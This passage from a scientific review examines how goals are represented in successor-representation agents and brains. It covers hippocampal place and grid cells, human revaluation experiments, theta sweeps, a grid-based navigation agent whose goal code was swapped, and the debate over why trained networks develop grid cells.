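In the corridor with water at B and food at D, an alternative set of features and weights can give the same values but be easy to misread. For the agent in A, ψ was (0.5, 0.125), and weights of (8, 0) for thirst and (0, 8) for hunger gave values of 4 and 1. Suppose a second agent predicts water and the total of water and food, so that its features are (0.5, 0.625). Its weights are (8, 0) when thirsty and (−8, 8) when hungry, and the values are again 4 and 1. The hungry agent is indifferent to water, and the −8 only subtracts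 the water from the total, but a researcher who interpreted the −8 on its own would conclude that the agent dislikes water.

The ambiguity is greater if A can differ from goal to goal. A third agent could keep its weights at (8, 0) and swap the two entries of its map whenever it became hungry. Its values would still be 4 and 1, but only the map would contain information about the goal. This differs from the better-known problem that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, because here the researcher may know the reward exactly and still not know where the agent stores it.

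Evidence from inside the agent can exclude the third case. The experimenter can hold the agent still, make it hungry instead of thirsty, and see which activity changes. They can also check the units that respond to water in front of the agent. Successor features add up the features of present and future states, so these units should respond the same way whatever the agent wants. If their response changes with hunger, the map contains information about the goal.

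Interventions can test both halves of the split. Replacing the supposed weights should redirect the agent from every starting point. Replacing the supposed map activity in A with activity recorded in C should make the agent choose as if it were standing in C, whatever its goal. A set of units that passes only one of these tests doesn't have the role the theory assigns to it.

None of these tests rules out a fixed mixture like the second agent's. Touati and Ollivier found the same freedom in forward-backward agents, where one can transform F, B and z together without changing any policy or value. They restrict it by making the components of B uncorrelated and equal in scale, but that still allows any rotation.

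This remaining freedom affects what each unit in the group means, but not where the goal is. A linear probe still works because it learns its own weighting of the units. The freedom does matter when researchers compare agents, because two networks trained separately on the same tasks can hold the same goals in different mixtures. A goal vector copied from one to the other would then be meaningless. To translate between them, researchers would first have to give both networks the same set of goals and work out how one code maps onto the other.

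## Evidence from animal and human brains

Most tests of the SR in the brain concern the hippocampus. Researchers have examined whether its place cells, and nearby grid cells, behave as the successor matrix M would, and whether people adapt to changed rewards and routes as an SR agent does. It is less clear where the brain holds r, the record of rewards. Studies have found signs of the goal in several brain regions, including some that should hold only M if the theory is right.

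### Place cells that fire ahead of time

In the theory, the activity of all place cells at one moment is a row of M, so the activity of one cell across the maze is a column. In the four-state corridor, where the agent always moves right, the column for C is 0.25 at A, 0.5 at B, 1 at C and 0 at D. A cell that encoded C would start firing at A, fire faster as the animal approached C, and stop firing once the animal had passed C. Its place field, the area in which it fires, would stretch backwards along the animal's path.

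Recorded place fields stretch backwards on tracks that animals run repeatedly in one direction. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) compared the SR with two simpler models. In one, a cell's firing depended on the straight-line distance to the centre of its field, and in the other on the length of the path there. Only the SR reproduced the backward stretch, because neither alternative accounts for the animal's usual direction of travel.

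Walls are a weaker test of the SR. Real place fields tend to stop at a barrier, which rules out the straight-line model, but the path-length model also predicts this. In a detour maze, experimenters found that a new barrier changed nearby fields much more than distant ones. The SR explains this too, because discounting leaves the entries for far-off states almost unchanged.

The evidence on rewards is mixed. Hollup and colleagues had animals swim round a ring-shaped pool of cloudy water to a hidden platform. The platform's segment contained the most place-field centres, followed by the segment just before it. The SR explains this without a reward signal in the hippocampus, because the animals lingered at the platform and always approached it from the same side, which raised their expected visits there and just before it. But the SR also predicts larger fields near the platform, and Hollup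 and colleagues found fields of roughly the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues concede that the SR is incomplete on this point.

### Grid cells and the shape of the room

Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells encode the eigenvectors of the successor matrix M, the patterns that M rescales without otherwise changing. In their simulations, walls changed these patterns much as they change the firing patterns of recorded grid cells. The patterns in the two halves of a square room resembled each other more than those in the two halves of a trapezoid. In a hairpin maze, the patterns broke into pieces that repeated in every other arm.

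The eigenvectors match real grids less well in rectangular rooms. Their spacing can differ along the long and short walls, whereas real grids usually have about the same spacing in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues reply that requiring values to be non-negative, which favours hexagons, also evens out the spacing.

The standard model also responds too slowly to new walls. It divides the floor into fixed squares, so a barrier has no effect on M until the animal has explored around it. Real place cells respond almost immediately, and some acquire a second field on the other side of the barrier. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, replaced the squares with boundary vector cells, neurons that fire when a wall is at a particular distance and direction. Their M predicts the future activity of these cells, and each simulated place cell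 sums boundary-cell activity, weighted by one row of M.

Inserting a wall immediately changed the activity of the simulated boundary cells and place cells, although the successor matrix M was still the same. About a fifth of the place cells gained a duplicate field. About a fifth of those then lost one of their two fields as the simulated animal explored and M was updated, which also happens in real rats. So an SR agent whose inputs describe the walls can react to a new wall before relearning anything.

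The new inputs did not make the grids more hexagonal. With them, the eigenvectors averaged −0.28 on a standard measure of hexagonal regularity, compared with −0.27 for the ordinary SR. In a square room, the eigenvectors regular enough to count as grid cells averaged 0.37. The fields did become rounder and more varied in strength, like those of real grid cells. The eigenvector account therefore explains how grids respond to walls better than it explains why they are hexagonal.

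### A better fit downstream

Boundary vector cells are common in the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the earlier model by using place cells as the inputs. They trained M on the recorded paths of rodents. Because rodents run along walls and linger in corners, the resulting successor features stretched along the walls and gathered in the corners, as the firing of many subicular neurons does.

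The researchers compared the model with recordings of 1,285 subicular cells. The model's proportion of boundary cells was 5.5% too low. The proportion was 17.2% too low for place cells alone and 58.9% too high for a model that spreads wall-tuned cells evenly over all distances and directions. In a one-metre square box, 6% of the successor features responded to corners, compared with 7% of the recorded cells and none of the place-cell inputs.

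A broader comparison measured how similar firing patterns were across different parts of the box, then correlated those similarities between model and brain. CA1 is the part of the hippocampus where researchers most often record place cells.

| Model | Correlation with subiculum | Correlation with CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| SR trained on real rodent paths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| SR trained on random wandering | 0.86 | 0.87 |
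| Place cells without an SR | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The SR trained on real paths was significantly better than either alternative in the subiculum, but none of the differences in CA1 was significant. This is awkward for the original theory, because plain place cells did about as well as the SR in the region the SR was meant to explain. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the subiculum predicts further into the future than CA1, and so reflects more of the animal's habits. Their recordings also came from open boxes, where movement is less predictable than on a one-way track, so the skew in CA1 was less likely to appear.

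De Cothi and Barry worked on both models, first deriving place cells from boundary cells and then helping to derive boundary cells from place cells. Both models fit some data well. Because the SR is this flexible, a good fit to one type of cell is only weak evidence of which region learns the map and which supplies its inputs.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Revaluation tests don't require researchers to choose which neurons to record. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) showed 58 people two chains of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. The participants then saw only the middle and final pictures. In some games the two rewards were swapped, and in others each middle picture now led to the other chain's final picture. The participants then said which starting picture they preferred, although they hadn't seen either since the change.

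Both changes reverse which choice is correct, but an SR learner should adapt only to the swapped rewards. A model-based planner should adapt equally well to both changes, and a model-free learner should adapt to neither.

People shifted their preferences significantly more after the rewards changed than after the links did, and they took longer to answer when the links had changed. But their preferences still shifted far more after the links changed than in control games where nothing had changed. An SR alone predicts no adaptation to changed links.

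In a second experiment, 88 people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a change of reward as after a change of route, but the odds after a change of route were still about ten times those in the control condition. The researchers' best explanation was that people combined the SR with model-based planning. This is plausible, but a mixture of two strategies can fit almost any result between their separate predictions.

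The castle experiment also had a harder condition, in which a large new reward appeared in a room that participants had had little reason to visit. This is the same problem as the reward at b2 in the previous section's tree. Participants did no better in this condition than when routes changed, although only a reward had changed. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that people learn about rewards faster than about routes, and suggests that their maps still reflected their old choices.

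In a larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers, in either a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. No standard model-based or model-free strategy explained their choices, nor did a mixture of the two. The researchers favour the explanation that people used an SR learned as if they had moved at random, perhaps compressed to keep only the places where rewards had been. They could not rule out a model-based planner that learns new rewards faster than new links. High-risk drinkers used the SR-like strategy no more than other participants, and both groups used it less in the bar, where their choices looked more model-free.

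The disagreement matters for inferring past goals from a map, because a random-policy map contains no information about them. Behavioural data may not settle the issue soon. Simulated agents in the 2026 task showed the expected SR pattern only when they discounted the future steeply, so a person with a long-range SR could have behaved like someone without one.

### Expectations in the visual cortex

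In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) looked for a predictive map using functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Thirty-five people watched four dots, A, B, C and D, flash one after another in fixed positions. After several hundred repetitions, the researchers occasionally flashed only one dot and measured activity in the patches of V1 (the first area of the cortex to process vision) that respond to the positions of the missing dots.

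When B flashed alone, the patches for C and D became more active than the patch for A. The SR fitted the V1 data better than a model in which any dot revives the whole sequence equally, though the margin was modest (p = 0.028). The next visual area, V2, showed no such effect. In the hippocampus, a classifier trained to identify the positions was right 15% of the time, only slightly above the 12.5% expected by chance, but it still found significantly more evidence for upcoming dots than for past ones.

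The results are stronger evidence that the brain predicts upcoming dots than that it predicts several steps ahead. The discount factor that best fitted V1 was 0.14, so a dot two steps ahead counted for only a seventh as much as the next one. A brain that predicted only the next dot would produce similar results. The hippocampal activity also faded gradually towards both past and future dots, whereas an SR for a one-way sequence would give past dots no weight. Since the participants weren't trying to reach a goal, the experiment tests for M but not r.

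### Where the goal shows up

Some neurons in the hippocampus track where rewards are. Gauthier and Tank, in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus* (2018), moved the reward while mice ran through virtual corridors. A small group of cells in CA1 and the subiculum was active only near the reward. The same cells were active near the reward in a different virtual environment, although most other cells changed their firing unpredictably. This is close to a general code for "reward here", but an observer couldn't use it to tell where a distant mouse was heading, because the cells are active only near the reward.

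*The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (Basu et al., 2021) reports that neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to evaluate outcomes, indicated the next destination before the journey began and throughout it. When a rat was about to go to the wrong place, the neurons indicated that place. Briefly disturbing this activity at the start of a journey led to navigational errors, so the rats evidently used it. To show that the activity sets the destination, the experimenters would have had to make it indicate a different goal and see the rat go there.

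*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby et al., 2024) reports a code for whole plans in the medial frontal cortex of mice. The researchers trained mice to visit four places in a repeating order, and changed the places from one task to the next. Most of the neurons tracked progress towards the next goal, however far away it was. Some also fired at a fixed lag from one particular step, such as a visit to a certain place. Together, these cells held the entire coming sequence at any moment. M could not do this because it loses the order of future visits.

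Goals also affect grid cells, according to *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (*Science*, August 2026). About ten times a second, grid cells and place cells fire in a rapid sequence, called a theta sweep, that runs from the animal's position out into the space around it. When a rat is simply exploring, successive sweeps alternate between the left and right of its heading. Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues asked whether the rat's interests could redirect these sweeps.

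The researchers dangled food from a fishing rod and moved it unpredictably while the rat chased it. The sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food, but this was weak evidence that they were tracking it, because a chasing rat usually faces its target and runs towards it. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight*, the team looked for rare moments when the food swung behind the rat, so that the rat had to turn its head one way while the food continued the other way. The sweeps followed the food, in some cases while the rat sat still.

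The team also tested rats without moving food to attract their senses. They let the rats into a dead-end tunnel too narrow to turn round in, so the animals had to back out. Just before a rat began to reverse, the direction signal in its brain turned by 180 degrees, towards the exit. This shows that the signal can change without a visible target. It doesn't show whether the signal represents the destination or the next movement, since both lay in the same direction.

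*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction*, a study of place cells, comes closer to separating them. It used a maze of small hexagonal platforms, on which a rat often could not move straight towards its goal. Neil Burgess, one of the investigators, said in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) that the sweeps still seemed to go towards the goal. In a third experiment, *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, rats learned three water locations that changed from session to session. Sweeps towards those locations appeared among the usual left-right ones.

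The signal that aims the sweeps comes from the parasubiculum, near the entorhinal cortex. Direction cells there can stop following the head's direction and signal the direction of a target instead, while head-direction cells in the thalamus and presubiculum keep following the head. So the rat's brain separates where the rat is facing from where the target is. The SR proposes a different separation, between map and reward.

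It is also unclear whether the sweeps indicate goals or only attention. Edvard Moser, who led the *Science* study with May-Britt Moser, said that anything that momentarily demands an animal's attention can draw the sweeps. An observer who inferred the rat's goal from its sweeps might therefore mistake something the rat had noticed for something it wanted. The three studies also recorded sweeps without redirecting them, so they don't show whether changing a sweep's direction would change where the rat goes.

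### Four hypotheses and a map that moves

These results give some support to each of the four ways of holding a goal. The orbitofrontal neurons look most like a location marker. The medial frontal neurons carry an explicit future code. Theta sweeps also preserve the order of future positions, but by activating cells one after another rather than giving each future step its own cells. Stachenfeld and colleagues regard such sequences as closer to step-by-step planning than to an SR, and suggest that the brain could use both, with the SR extending the reach of each sweep. Cached values would produce model-free choices like those in the virtual bar.

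Separate reward weights are harder to find. The hippocampal reward cells are the closest candidate, because they signal reward wherever it is. But the experiments with bait, water and hidden rewards moved the target without changing what the animal wanted, so their results fit either reward weights or a location marker. Recordings of neural activity would also miss any weights stored in synapses, where Russek and colleagues suggested the brain keeps them.

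The larger problem is that goals alter the map. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a study by Jozsef Csicsvari's group in which the firing fields of rats' grid cells deformed around hidden rewards. A learned SR could explain this if the rats' habits had also changed, since regular trips to one place alter M and its eigenvectors. Habits can't explain faster changes, such as those reported in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*. Mice in that study had to navigate by their own sense of movement, and their grid patterns shifted within a single trial to line up with an object that mattered to the task. The direction represented by the grid cells also drifted, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head home.

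Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, built a model in which reward information feeds directly into the map. A layer of simulated neurons forms its own place fields from spatial input and input related to rewards or objects, whereas earlier models assumed a fixed, even spread of place cells. On a straight track, the inputs are 600 grid cells and 600 reward cells. Half of the reward cells fire just before the reward and half just after. A further layer learns successor features of the resulting place cells. The place fields cluster around the reward, as they do in recorded animals.

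The model uses the SR but doesn't cleanly separate the predictive map from reward. Suppose a cell fires at D in the corridor only because there is food at D. With γ = 0.5, its expected future activity from A is 0.125, which is also the value at A of one unit of food at D. If the food moves to B, the correct expected activity becomes 0.5, and the agent has to relearn it by experience. A map that includes such cells contains part of the value, so it adapts slowly when the food moves, as model-free learning does. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki also give their agent a separate estimate of reward, so it holds information about the goal in two places.

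That complicates the search for a goal, because in such an agent a probe on either the map or the reward estimate would find it. Overwriting only one would leave the agent with conflicting information, so an intervention might fail only because the experimenter had changed half of the goal.

### Can the hippocampus learn an SR, and does it have to?

One objection is that M is usually learned from temporal-difference errors, and nobody has shown that hippocampal networks compute them. George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, argue that the hippocampus may not need to. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a well-established learning rule, strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. This rule works over tens of milliseconds, while an animal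 takes seconds to cross a place field, but theta sweeps repeat the order of places fast enough for the rule to apply.

George and colleagues simulated an animal running in one direction round a five-metre loop. After 30 minutes, the learned connections accounted for 87% of the variance in the true successor matrix. Without the fast sequences, they accounted for 63%, and learning was more than four times slower. In a two-room environment, the connections learned with the sequences accounted for 74% of the variance. Some simulated connections switched between exciting and inhibiting their targets, which real neurons can't do, though the researchers suggest that extra inhibitory cells might solve this.

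CA3, the region of the hippocampus that sends input to CA1, seems to learn differently. Its connections can strengthen when two neurons fire close together in either order. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, proved that a symmetric rule like this also produces an SR, but for an average of the animal's movements forwards and backwards in time. On a circular track, the resulting map is the same whether the animal runs clockwise or anticlockwise. In the simulations, place fields shifted less with repeated running in CA3 than in CA1, which matches earlier recordings from the two regions.

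A map like this reflects the animal's habits less and the layout more. It helped a simulated agent reach new targets without relearning, except in environments where some moves couldn't be reversed. It might also explain why Ekman and colleagues found faint hippocampal activity for past dots. If the brain keeps both kinds of map, traces of old goals should be stronger in CA1 than in CA3, and recordings from the same animal could support either a habit-based SR or a random-policy one, depending on where the electrodes are.

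A more basic objection is that navigation may not require the hippocampus. The Transmitter's *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (2026) reported in November that some mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex could still learn and remember their way through a complex maze. A separate team found that ordinary mice carry information about their location throughout the brain.

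These findings weaken any argument that infers a map in the hippocampus from an animal's success in a maze, but they don't show that the hippocampus lacks an SR. A brain that develops without a hippocampus may rely on other circuits, and it is unclear whether ordinary mice use the same ones to learn the maze. Information about location is also not a prediction of future locations, so the brain-wide signals may be unrelated to M. As the V1 results also suggest, a brain may hold predictive maps in several places, so an experimenter who finds one can't assume that it is the one guiding the animal.

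## Navigation networks that developed grid-like codes

Experimenters can overwrite a goal representation in an artificial network, which they can rarely do in a brain. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track its position and found that some of its units resembled grid cells. They then made the network part of an agent that learned to return to a goal by direct routes. The grid-like units in the agent's map developed in training, but the designers supplied the goal representation.

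### Learning to track position

The first network learned path integration in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. It received the speed and turning of a simulated rat as input. A recurrent layer of 128 units, which carries information from one time step to the next, fed a further layer of 512 units. The network used that layer's output to produce the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. The researchers calculated the target activity from the rat's true position and heading and used it to correct the network at every time step.

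So the network had to reproduce a place code that the researchers had written, rather than output its coordinates. Each cell in that code responded most strongly at one spot and more weakly further away.

After training, the network's estimate of its position was off by an average of 16 cm at the end of a 15-second run, compared with 91 cm before training. In the 512-unit layer, 129 units (25.2%) counted as grid-like, meaning that their hexagonal pattern was more regular than in 95% of maps in which the researchers had shuffled the firing fields at random. Another 10.2% of units resembled head-direction cells, and 8.7% resembled cells that fire near walls. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of units were grid-like.

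The result depended on dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, in this case half of the 512-unit layer at each step. Networks trained without dropout developed no grid-like units, so even in the original study, learning to path integrate was not enough to produce them.

### How the agent got its goal

The agent combined this grid network with a vision module and a policy network, which chose actions and estimated value. Only the policy network learned from reward. The grid network still learned to reproduce the activity of place and head-direction cells, and no error signals passed between it and the policy network, so reward never shaped the grid code directly. In the agent, 21.4% of the units in the corresponding layer were grid-like.

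In the simplest task, the agent had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena. The goal moved at the start of each episode. Reaching it earned 10 points and sent the agent to a random location, from which it could return for more. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the system saved the activity of the layer that contained the grid-like units. It then fed this activity, the goal grid code, into the policy network as an additional input for the rest of the episode. Until the agent first found the goal, this input was all zeros.

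The goal grid code marks a location in the same format as the code for the agent's current position. It does not specify what that location is worth, so it is not a set of reward weights.

An agent can work out the way to a goal from two grid-like codes, one for its own position and one for the goal's. On a track of twelve squares, suppose one group of units repeats every three squares and another every four. An agent on square 5 has the code (2, 1), the remainders after dividing 5 by 3 and by 4. A goal on square 10 has the code (1, 2). Subtracting the agent's code from the goal's gives (2, 1), because the first difference, −1, wraps round to 2. The only move of six squares or fewer that fits both numbers is five squares to the right. Computing the direction and distance to a goal in this way is called vector-based navigation.

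To test the goal code, Banino and colleagues waited until the agent had reached the goal six times, then replaced the saved code with one recorded at a random point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled it, although there was no reward there. The edit therefore redirected the agent rather than just disorienting it. The paper shows example paths but doesn't report how often the edit worked.

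### Navigation scores and shortcuts

Banino and colleagues compared the agent with two other agents and a professional game player. One agent received the true activity of simulated place cells for its current location and the goal instead of grid codes. The other was a standard reinforcement-learning agent with neither grid codes nor place-cell activity. The table gives average points per episode.

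| Environment | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | Standard agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 289 | 238 | 112 | – |
| Several rooms | 347 | 259 | 137 | 261 |
| Several rooms with changing doors | 284 | 91 | 49 | 241 |
| Larger maze with changing doors | 367 | 176 | 219 | – |

The comparison with the place-cell agent is the most informative because that agent also received a goal code. It was even given its exact location, while the grid agent had to estimate its own. The human score is less informative because the player had only ten practice episodes in each environment, while each agent trained for a billion steps. Scores in the larger maze aren't comparable with the others because its episodes lasted more than twice as long.

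The shortcut tests resemble the revaluation tests in which only the routes change. In one maze, five corridors separated the agent from the goal, and only the door to the fifth was open at first. Once the agent had reached the goal, all five doors opened. The grid agent switched to the more direct corridors and averaged 124 points, about twice as many as either of the other agents. In a second maze, the shortest corridors stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so no agent had been inside or seen into them. When they opened, the grid agent used them, while the others kept to their old routes. The agents' connections stayed fixed during both tests, so none could adapt by retraining.

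An agent that updates its SR only by walking should fail such tests. The grid agent can pass without an SR, because if it knows the goal's direction, it can take any open door that leads that way. It must also have learned to go around walls, since a purely directional strategy would leave it stuck in a dead end.

Its value estimates also look unlike those of an SR agent. Banino and colleagues plotted the estimates across one example of the larger maze and found that they roughly followed the straight-line distance to the goal. Values computed from an SR should follow the length of the routes the agent takes, so two squares on either side of a long wall could have very different values.

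### Signs of the goal inside the policy network

If the agent navigates by vectors, the policy network should compute the distance and direction to the goal from its two grid codes. Banino and colleagues trained linear probes to decode both quantities from the network's activity during a short period soon after the agent had landed in a new place. The correlation between decoded and true values was higher than in the place-cell agent, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction in the open arena, and by 0.44 and 0.52 in the maze with several rooms.

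This part of the agent's goal representation was learned. The designers supplied the goal's location but did not program the policy network to calculate the distance to it. But like the code for "one square to the right" described earlier, distance and direction are relative to the agent, so the same code refers to a different destination from each starting point.

The evidence that the agent uses these quantities is also weaker than the evidence for the goal code. The agent's path to the goal tended to be less accurate when the probe was less accurate, but the correlations were only about 0.22 in magnitude. Banino and colleagues didn't overwrite the direction inside the policy network to see whether the agent turned.

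An agent trained without the goal code averaged 123 points in the open arena, only slightly more than the standard agent's 112. This comparison shows how well an agent can learn to perform without the code. Silencing the code in an agent that has already been trained would test how much that agent depends on it.

The agent without a goal code still received its current grid code and a signal whenever it earned a reward, and its policy network had a memory. It could have learned to store its location when it reached the goal, but its low score suggests that it seldom did so in a usable form. In this case, a good map and a task that rewarded remembering the goal were not enough for a usable goal representation to emerge reliably on its own, though other training methods might have succeeded.

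In a separate test, the researchers silenced part of the goal code in a trained agent. They had randomly silenced 20% of the code during training, since an agent that had always received the full code might have failed completely. The agent averaged 126 points when they silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units, 153 when they silenced a random quarter, and 152 when they silenced a similar number of units with several irregular firing fields. A probe also decoded the distance to the goal less accurately after they silenced the most grid-like units (a correlation of 0.38) than after they silenced a random quarter (0.45).

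The grid-like units carried more of the useful information about the goal than other units, though the difference was modest. It is hard to say how much damage any of the lesions did, because there is no score for the same agent with its goal code intact.

The study shows that a policy network can learn to use a location marker and that replacing the marker can redirect the agent, but not that networks develop location markers without help. The agent is therefore best treated as a positive control, like the successor-feature agents described earlier.

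### Why the units form grids

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization* (2018), Cueva and Wei also trained networks to track position from velocity, and found periodic units at about the same time. In square arenas, these units formed square grids rather than the triangular lattice of real grid cells.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explain why one network might form squares and another hexagons. Their theory ignores movement and asks how a unit's activity should vary across the room if it is to help reproduce the place cells. Let P be a table with a row for each location and a column for each place cell, and let g be the activity of one hidden unit at each location. The best g minimises

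‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1.

The first term measures how much of the place code the unit fails to reproduce, and σ(g) penalizes negative activity. The first term expands to a constant minus gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ measures how similar the place code is at every pair of locations. Without the penalty, the best g is therefore the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue.

The ring of eight squares used earlier to find the eigenvectors of M shows what this means. Suppose that each place cell has activity 1 on its own square and 0.5 on the two neighbouring squares. Alternatively, suppose that it has activity 1 on its own square and −0.5 on the squares two steps away on either side. This second type has a *surround*, a zone in which activity falls below its normal level. In both cases the eigenvectors of Σ are waves round the ring, and they are also the eigenvectors of the SR for an agent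 that steps left or right at random. Only the eigenvalues differ:

| Times the wave goes round the ring | Σ, plain place cells | Σ, place cells with a surround | SR with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no variation) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.91 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

With plain place cells, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue is constant, so a single unit does best with the same activity everywhere. Adding a surround gives the largest eigenvalue to the wave that completes two cycles around the loop, and the unit becomes active every four squares. The researcher's choice of surround therefore determines the grid spacing.

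The table also weakens the link between grid-like codes and the SR. The place cells in this example encode only the agent's current location, but their eigenvectors are the same as those of a map of expected visits. A grid-like unit is therefore not evidence that the network predicts where the agent will go.

In a two-dimensional room, a surround gives waves of the same wavelength nearly equal eigenvalues, whatever their direction. If the place fields are wide compared with the room, the only suitable waves that fit run parallel to the walls, and they combine into square grids like Cueva and Wei's. Many waves fit when the fields are narrow, and the units become irregular mixtures of them unless there are further constraints. A penalty on negative activity favours hexagons, for the reason given earlier.

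Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions on three networks: a simple recurrent network, a more complex one modelled on Banino and colleagues', and a feedforward network that received place-cell activity but no velocity input. All three produced square grids when the place cells were broad and had no surround. When the place cells had a surround, the networks produced irregular patterns, or hexagonal grids if the researchers also prevented negative activity or negative connections. The feedforward network did no path integration, so its grids must have come from the place code and the constraints.

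They also questioned whether Banino and colleagues had found grid cells. Smoothing a map of random numbers produces blobs of similar size, some of which fall into a roughly hexagonal arrangement. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in the 2018 network scored no higher for hexagonal regularity than smoothed random maps. The 25.2% figure depends on a comparison with shuffled firing fields, which is evidently an easier test. None of this affects the agent's navigation scores or the goal swap, because the swap replaced the whole layer's activity regardless of its units' firing patterns.

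### The dispute over training targets

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test how often grids appear. They varied the type of network, the training method and, most importantly, the format in which the network had to report its position. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal regularity.

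According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity. Even that figure is generous, since Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated their search on settings that had produced grids before. Most networks learned to track their position with every kind of target, but few of the targets led to grids:

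| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical coordinates | None |
| Distance and angle from a fixed point | None |
| Place cells with a simple bell-shaped field | Almost never |
| Place cells with a surround, made by subtracting a broad bell curve from a narrow one | Rarely |
| The same, with each curve first rescaled so that activity across all cells adds up to 1 | Often, at suitable widths |
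| The rescaled version, with several fields of different sizes | None |

The difference between the two kinds of surround was easy to miss because earlier papers by Sorscher and others described the simple subtraction, while their code used the rescaled version. Schaeffer and colleagues densely searched the settings where the simple subtraction can produce grids under the theory, and found that one run in 1,086 scored better than networks trained with the rescaled version. Two more runs with the same settings as that run but different random starting points failed.

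The last row of the table is the biggest problem for this explanation of real grid cells, because real place cells often have several fields of different sizes. Even the successful networks also differed from the brain in their grid spacing. Grid cells in rodents come in distinct groups, each with its own spacing, but almost all of the networks developed just one spacing, which the researchers had set by choosing the width of the place fields.

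Sorscher and co-authors replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues describe and answer that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, Sorscher's group took the original criticism to be that earlier work had depended on undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that their theory already explained when grids would and would not appear. Sorscher's group also presented simulations in which grids persisted when the width of the place fields changed, and released code that produced lattices from simple bell-shaped fields.

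Schaeffer and colleagues disputed both simulations. The reply varied the width only from 11 to 13 cm, while their own search covered 8 to 20 cm. They repeated that search with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, matching the size of the reply's networks, and the grids were still sensitive to width. The lattices from bell-shaped fields were square, and they depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular training algorithm. Changing any of these could remove the lattices, although the network still tracked its position well.

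They also found a fault in the theory's explanation of hexagons. Preventing negative activity made networks more hexagonal, as predicted, but it increased their tendency to form square grids even more. Some networks contained both kinds.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Sorscher and colleagues list a surround and non-negative activity as essential for hexagons, and they accept that the existence of grid cells doesn't imply path integration. The groups disagree over whether these conditions are natural enough to support a claim that path integration leads to grids. The results from the 11,000 networks favour Schaeffer and colleagues on this point. If networks learn the task nearly every time but form grids only with particular targets, then the choice of targets mostly explains the grids.

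Schaeffer and colleagues draw a more general lesson, which also applies to the SR. Many different training objectives can lead to the same pattern of activity, and one objective can have many solutions. Researchers therefore can't infer what a network learned to do from the presence of a grid, or the reverse. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that it is unsurprising when a network with many adjustable parameters reproduces a result researchers already know.

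### Spatial units in networks that don't navigate

If grid-like units come from the training target, they should appear even in networks that don't track movement. Schaeffer and colleagues point to shallow autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input, that formed grid-like units when the input was a suitable place code. Like the feedforward network in Sorscher and colleagues' tests, these autoencoders received no information about velocity.

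Other kinds of spatial cell are even easier to find. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love found units resembling place cells, head-direction cells and cells that respond to borders in image-recognition networks, even in untrained networks with random connections. This happens because nearby viewpoints produce similar images, so a unit that responds to any broad feature of the image will tend to be active in one part of a room. When they excluded the spatial-looking units, they could still decode spatial information from the rest.

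Sorscher and colleagues got a different result when they removed units from a network that tracked its position. Removing the most grid-like units made its position estimates much worse, while removing the least grid-like units had little effect. A path-integrating network has to carry its estimate forward from one moment to the next, so damage to the units that maintain the estimate can affect every later step, whereas an image-recognition network gets a fresh view of the room at every location and has many units with overlapping information about it.

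This difference is a reason to remove units while the network performs the task, rather than exclude them from a probe's data. Even then, a drop in performance shows only that performance depended on those units. Sorscher and colleagues' network had no destination, so its grid units can't have represented one.

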